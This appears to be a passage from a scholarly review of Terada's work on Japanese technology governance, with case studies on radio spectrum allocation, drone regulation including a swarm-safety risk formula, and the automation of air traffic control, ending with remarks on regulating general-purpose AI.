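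Terada is still studying whether a body should be set up to assess risks. The work is part of her generative AI project, which began in 2024 with funding from the Japan Science and Technology Agency. She leads the group working on system design and governance, other groups cover law and social surveys, and Sogabe advises on constitutional questions. The project's report for fiscal 2024 describes seminars on disinformation, bankruptcy and China's digital currency, but contains no findings about the proposed body. The priorities for the following year were to cooperate with Europe, prepare the surveys, and bring the results to international and policy debates. The project can run until March 2028.

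## What do the case studies show?

The radio spectrum case fits Terada's argument best, because Japan later changed who judges the use of frequencies and kept most of the surrounding procedure. Drones and air traffic control fit less well, because binding rules came early for drones and the experts in air traffic control already worked inside a ministry.

### Radio spectrum

High radio frequencies carry more information than low ones, but they don't travel as far, so they need more base stations and cost more to use. Terada explained in *今後の電波有効利用*, a set of slides for the communications ministry, that newcomers therefore crowd into the convenient bands. Under the Radio Act, the communications minister decides who gets a licence.

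For mobile networks, the communications ministry compared applicants' plans instead of selling frequencies to the highest bidder. The criteria listed in the ministry's *電波法の一部を改正する法律案について* (2019) include the share of the country an applicant would cover and its support for companies that rent network capacity. A bill that year made the value each applicant put on the frequency one factor among several, and the winner would pay that amount to the treasury.

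Every year since fiscal 2003, the ministry has also surveyed how licensees use their frequencies. Since 2004 it has published an annual plan for moving users between bands, as its *周波数再編アクションプラン* (2018) explains. According to an older ministry slide, the survey covered the number of stations, the traffic, the age of the equipment, and whether users could switch to an alternative such as optical fibre.

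Alongside these formal steps, officials used administrative guidance, which consists of requests that nobody is legally required to follow. *電波監理政策と行政指導* (Terada and Itakura, 2018) examines the role of this guidance while the government was trying to make allocation more transparent. A dispute over a Tokyo television licence, which Inoue (2001) discusses in *公法判例研究（三）*, shows why transparency matters. Broadcasting officials practised "unification adjustment", in which rival applicants combined into one. A refused applicant sued, and the Tokyo High Court dismissed the claim in 1998. When applicants merge, officials don't have to rank them publicly, but a court then has little to review.

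Guidance did not always work, either. *モバイルサービスをめぐる政策動向* (Akimoto 2019) reports that the ministry issued guidelines in 2016 against excessive discounts on handsets, but dealers the guidelines did not cover kept discounting. In 2018 the ministry asked mobile carriers to let customers leave without a penalty after two years, but switching did not become much cheaper. By March 2019 it was proposing to amend the telecommunications statute. These results fit poorly with Terada's later remark that Japanese soft law has at times worked like hard law, though "at times" allows for failures.

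In *技術革新と電波割当制度*, Terada and Itakura (2017) discuss a proposal in the government's growth strategy for a third party to audit the frequencies held by public bodies. Police forces and defence units have no paying customers to lose, so they have little reason to give up a band they barely use. An auditor would presumably compare what each body holds with what it transmits, and ask whether newer equipment would need less spectrum. The strategy also called for an estimate of the frequencies' value. The ministry could do both itself, but it would be judging its own allocations.

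Japan has since adopted something close to this. *電波監理審議会による有効利用評価について* (communications ministry, 2022) describes an amendment that moved the evaluation from the minister to the Radio Regulatory Council. The council can question licensees and make recommendations, and the minister has to report back on what the ministry did about them. If a mobile carrier's band is rated poorly, the ministry can reallocate it.

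The change is smaller than it looks. The council's five members are all part-time, and a division of the same ministry runs its office, according to the Cabinet Secretariat's list of advisory councils. In addition, the grounds for reallocation concern mobile carriers, whereas the 2017 proposal was aimed at public bodies. The change is a fair test of whether it matters who judges, but it does not test the fully separate body Terada had in mind.

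A 2025 amendment took a different approach by allowing Japan to auction certain frequencies above 6 GHz, as the officials who drafted it explain in *電波法及び放送法の一部を改正する法律*. An auction gives officials less discretion in choosing the winner, so an independent body has less to check at that stage. This supports Terada's view that tools and organisations belong together, although here the auction does some of the work she wanted an organisation to do.

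### Four comparisons with the EU

Terada's other telecommunications chapters look mainly to the EU. In the introduction, Terada recommends Europe's open-internet policy as a reference for Japan on network neutrality, and singles out BEREC, the body through which national telecommunications regulators coordinate. BEREC writes guidelines on how those regulators should apply the EU's binding rules, so it is a good example of an expert body using soft law under a statute. It is a less obvious model for Japan, because the EU needs BEREC to coordinate regulators from every member state, whereas Japan has one ministry.

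The other comparisons offer less specific lessons. For connected devices, the introduction uses EU policy as a reference point but does not recommend copying a particular rule. Terada reports that the EU strongly promotes data portability, a person's right to take their data from one service to another, and counts it among citizens' fundamental rights, but does not say that Japan should do the same. On platforms, Terada drew implications for Japan from a European Commission proposal to make them more transparent with business users. Japan passed its own platform law in May 2020, which requires large platforms to disclose their terms and report each year to the economy minister. This is co-regulation, but with a minister as the supervisor. Terada's 2020 grant report also recommends the EU's "realistic" methods of enforcement, which is perhaps the easiest lesson to transfer, since it does not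 depend on having many regulators to coordinate.

### Drones and the idea of a drone highway

Until 2015, Japanese law treated drones as model aircraft and restricted them only where they might endanger planes, in principle above 250 metres. In April 2015, a drone carrying traces of radioactive material turned up on the roof of the prime minister's office. The Diet amended the Civil Aeronautics Act that September, and the new rules took effect in December.

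*Drone Swarm設計のリスク軽減を取り入れた法的設計* (Sekiguchi, Terada and colleagues, 2018) describes Japan's rules for drone flights. Operators need the transport minister's permission to fly where they might endanger planes or above densely populated districts. Wherever they fly, they must normally do so in daylight, keep the drone in sight and stay at least 30 metres from other people and their property. They also need approval to fly over crowds, carry dangerous goods or drop objects. A delivery company would need several exemptions, because its drones travel out of sight, approach houses and may lower parcels from the air.

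A separate 2016 law deals with security. It bans drone flights over and around sites such as the Diet, the prime minister's office and nuclear plants, no matter how safe the drone is.

In March 2017, the power company TEPCO and the mapmaker Zenrin proposed a "drone highway" along power lines. Zenrin would map the pylons and cables in three dimensions so that drones could navigate by them and avoid collisions, and "drone ports" would recharge and repair the aircraft. Sekiguchi and colleagues raise three legal problems with drone delivery: a falling aircraft could hurt someone, its camera could invade people's privacy, and its flight over private land could infringe the owner's rights. A fixed route reduces the risk of injury, because planners can keep people and fragile objects away from the ground below. It also involves fewer landowners. But a right to hang cables over a field does not obviously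 include a right to fly drones over it, and because the route ends at a port, the last stretch to the customer's door remains a problem.

For that stretch, the paper suggests replacing one large drone with a swarm of small ones that share the load. If one fails, the others drop it and fly on. The expected number of deaths per flight hour, *p*, is then

p = [1 − (1 − f)ⁿ] × D × E × [s·k₁·A₁ + (1 − s)·kₙ·Aₙ]

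Here *f* is each drone's failure rate, *n* is the number of drones, *D* is the population density below, *E* is the probability that people there are exposed, and *s* is the probability that the swarm successfully sheds the broken drone. *k* is the probability that a falling object kills the person it hits, and *A* is the object's area seen from above. Both are given first for one drone and then for the whole swarm. Adding drones makes a failure more likely but each falling object less deadly. In the simulation, ten 100-gram drones were about as safe as one 200-gram drone if shedding worked 99.9% of the time. Both the 99.9% rate and the premise that the drones would almost never hit each other were assumptions.

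At the time, the aviation rules applied to drones weighing 200 grams or more. The paper argues that regulators should judge a swarm by its probability of causing harm instead of its total weight, and that a third-party body should certify both the drones and the shedding. This is the most concrete job that any of the case studies gives such a body. However, the law kept its weight threshold and lowered it to 100 grams, so the rules would now cover every drone in the ten-drone swarm.

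Binding law has grown steadily since the book came out. In June 2020 the Diet made drone registration compulsory (Nishimura & Asahi, 2020). *ドローンにまつわる法規制について* (One Asia Lawyers, 2025) describes a system that also includes aircraft certificates and pilot licences. The 2018 paper suggested basing licences on the standards of private training organisations, whose certificates already simplified applications for flight permission. Japan began to abolish this simplified process in December 2025. The police were also considering wider no-fly zones around protected sites.

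Terazaki and Yamada (2025), in *Latest Development in Diverse Uses of the Airspace (Part 1)*, credit the legal framework in place since 2015 with making business more predictable and helping the commercial use of drones. This counts against waiting for a technology to settle before legislating, because drones were still changing quickly in 2015 and the Diet repeatedly amended the statute afterwards.

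Officials have used guidelines for the drone highway, the approach Terada preferred for uncertain technology. The economy ministry and two public agencies issued a guideline for operators of drone routes in May 2025. A draft of version 2.0 existed by March 2026, which shows how fast officials can revise soft law. The draft also records a July 2025 edition, which followed a public consultation but left the main text unchanged. The economy ministry, which helped write the guideline, also promotes the industry.

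### Keeping services running in shrinking towns

In the supplement to chapter 5, Terada urges shrinking municipalities to consider drones and self-driving vehicles, and gives examples in slides for the communications ministry. Drones could bring medicines and care supplies to mountain villages after loss-making bus routes close. The state might treat them as infrastructure, perhaps with priority access to radio frequencies. In April 2026, a ministry committee had a draft report on radio licensing for new kinds of aircraft, including flying cars.

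The slides also cover practical problems. Terada asked whether the drones in the city of Chiba's home delivery plan could reach each household, whether they could fly in rain and at night, and whether strangers might catch them. Self-driving vehicles have got further. The town of Eiheiji in Fukui began running small driverless vehicles on a fixed path in 2023, but they stopped for some months after one touched a parked bicycle. A town short of staff may struggle to investigate such an incident, so automation could leave it more dependent on the supplier or on a ministry. The book's last case study, on smart cities, extends the discussion of self-driving vehicles to the running of whole towns.

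### Air traffic control

Terada chose air traffic control as a field where AI could not take over completely. The introduction attributes this to the field's special character without saying much more, but several features of the work make it hard to automate. Controllers handle emergencies too rare to provide much training data, work largely by voice, and guide aircraft that carry different equipment. An automated system would also need every plane and ground vehicle to receive its instructions reliably.

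Automation abroad was more modest at the time. Sweden had been running an airport from a remote tower since 2015, with controllers watching screens in another town. In January 2019, Britain's air traffic company began testing an AI system at Heathrow that used camera images to alert controllers when a plane had left the runway. Both systems kept a person in charge, which is consistent with Terada's view.

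In Japan, the instructions that pilots must follow legally come from the transport minister, and air traffic controllers give them on the minister's behalf. If software gave them instead, it would be an open question whether the minister had really made the decision. The state normally has to pay compensation only if an official was at fault, and there may be no such official if the software made a mistake that nobody could have foreseen. A court might instead treat the system as a defective public facility, for which the state can be liable without fault, but software does not fit easily into that category.

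Controllers can also face criminal charges. In January 2001, a trainee confused two Japan Airlines flights and told the wrong one to descend, while the warning system in its cockpit told the crew to climb. The captain obeyed the controller. The planes narrowly missed each other, and the violent manoeuvre injured dozens of people. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of the trainee and the supervisor. International rules now require pilots to follow the cockpit system when it conflicts with the controller. The law has therefore given one narrow decision to a machine without replacing the controller. This suggests that sorting individual decisions is more useful than Terada's usual approach of sorting whole fields.

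Japanese aviation was still far from full automation in the mid-2020s. In January 2024 an airliner landing at Haneda hit a coast guard plane on the runway, killing five people on the smaller plane. Investigators later reported that the controller did not notice a warning on a screen in the tower. In *航空交通へのデジタル技術の活用について*, the Mitsubishi Research Institute (2024) told the transport ministry that controllers had alerts and electronic flight records, but pilots still had to look out for other aircraft and vehicles on the ground. Drivers near the runway relied on their eyes and the radio. In an October 2025 talk on the future of the service, the ministry's air traffic control chief was still presenting post-collision safety measures, alongside plans for growing traffic. Regulators elsewhere had begun to prepare for more AI in aviation, and PwC Consulting (2024) compared the American and European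 roadmaps as part of a Japanese project on drones and flying cars.

Japan's air traffic controllers, like its meteorologists, are experts who work inside the transport ministry. Murakami (2026), in *「専門行政官」としての航空管制官*, studies them as "specialist administrative officials" with their own recruitment and training. Japan therefore built up its expertise in this field without a commission.

Conclusions about general-purpose AI are harder to draw. Air traffic control has a single purpose, international standards and a trained person who can take over when a system fails. A company that releases a general-purpose model may not know how people will use it, and many users could not tell when the model was wrong. None of the cases tests whether one regulator, independent or not, could become expert in a technology with so many uses.
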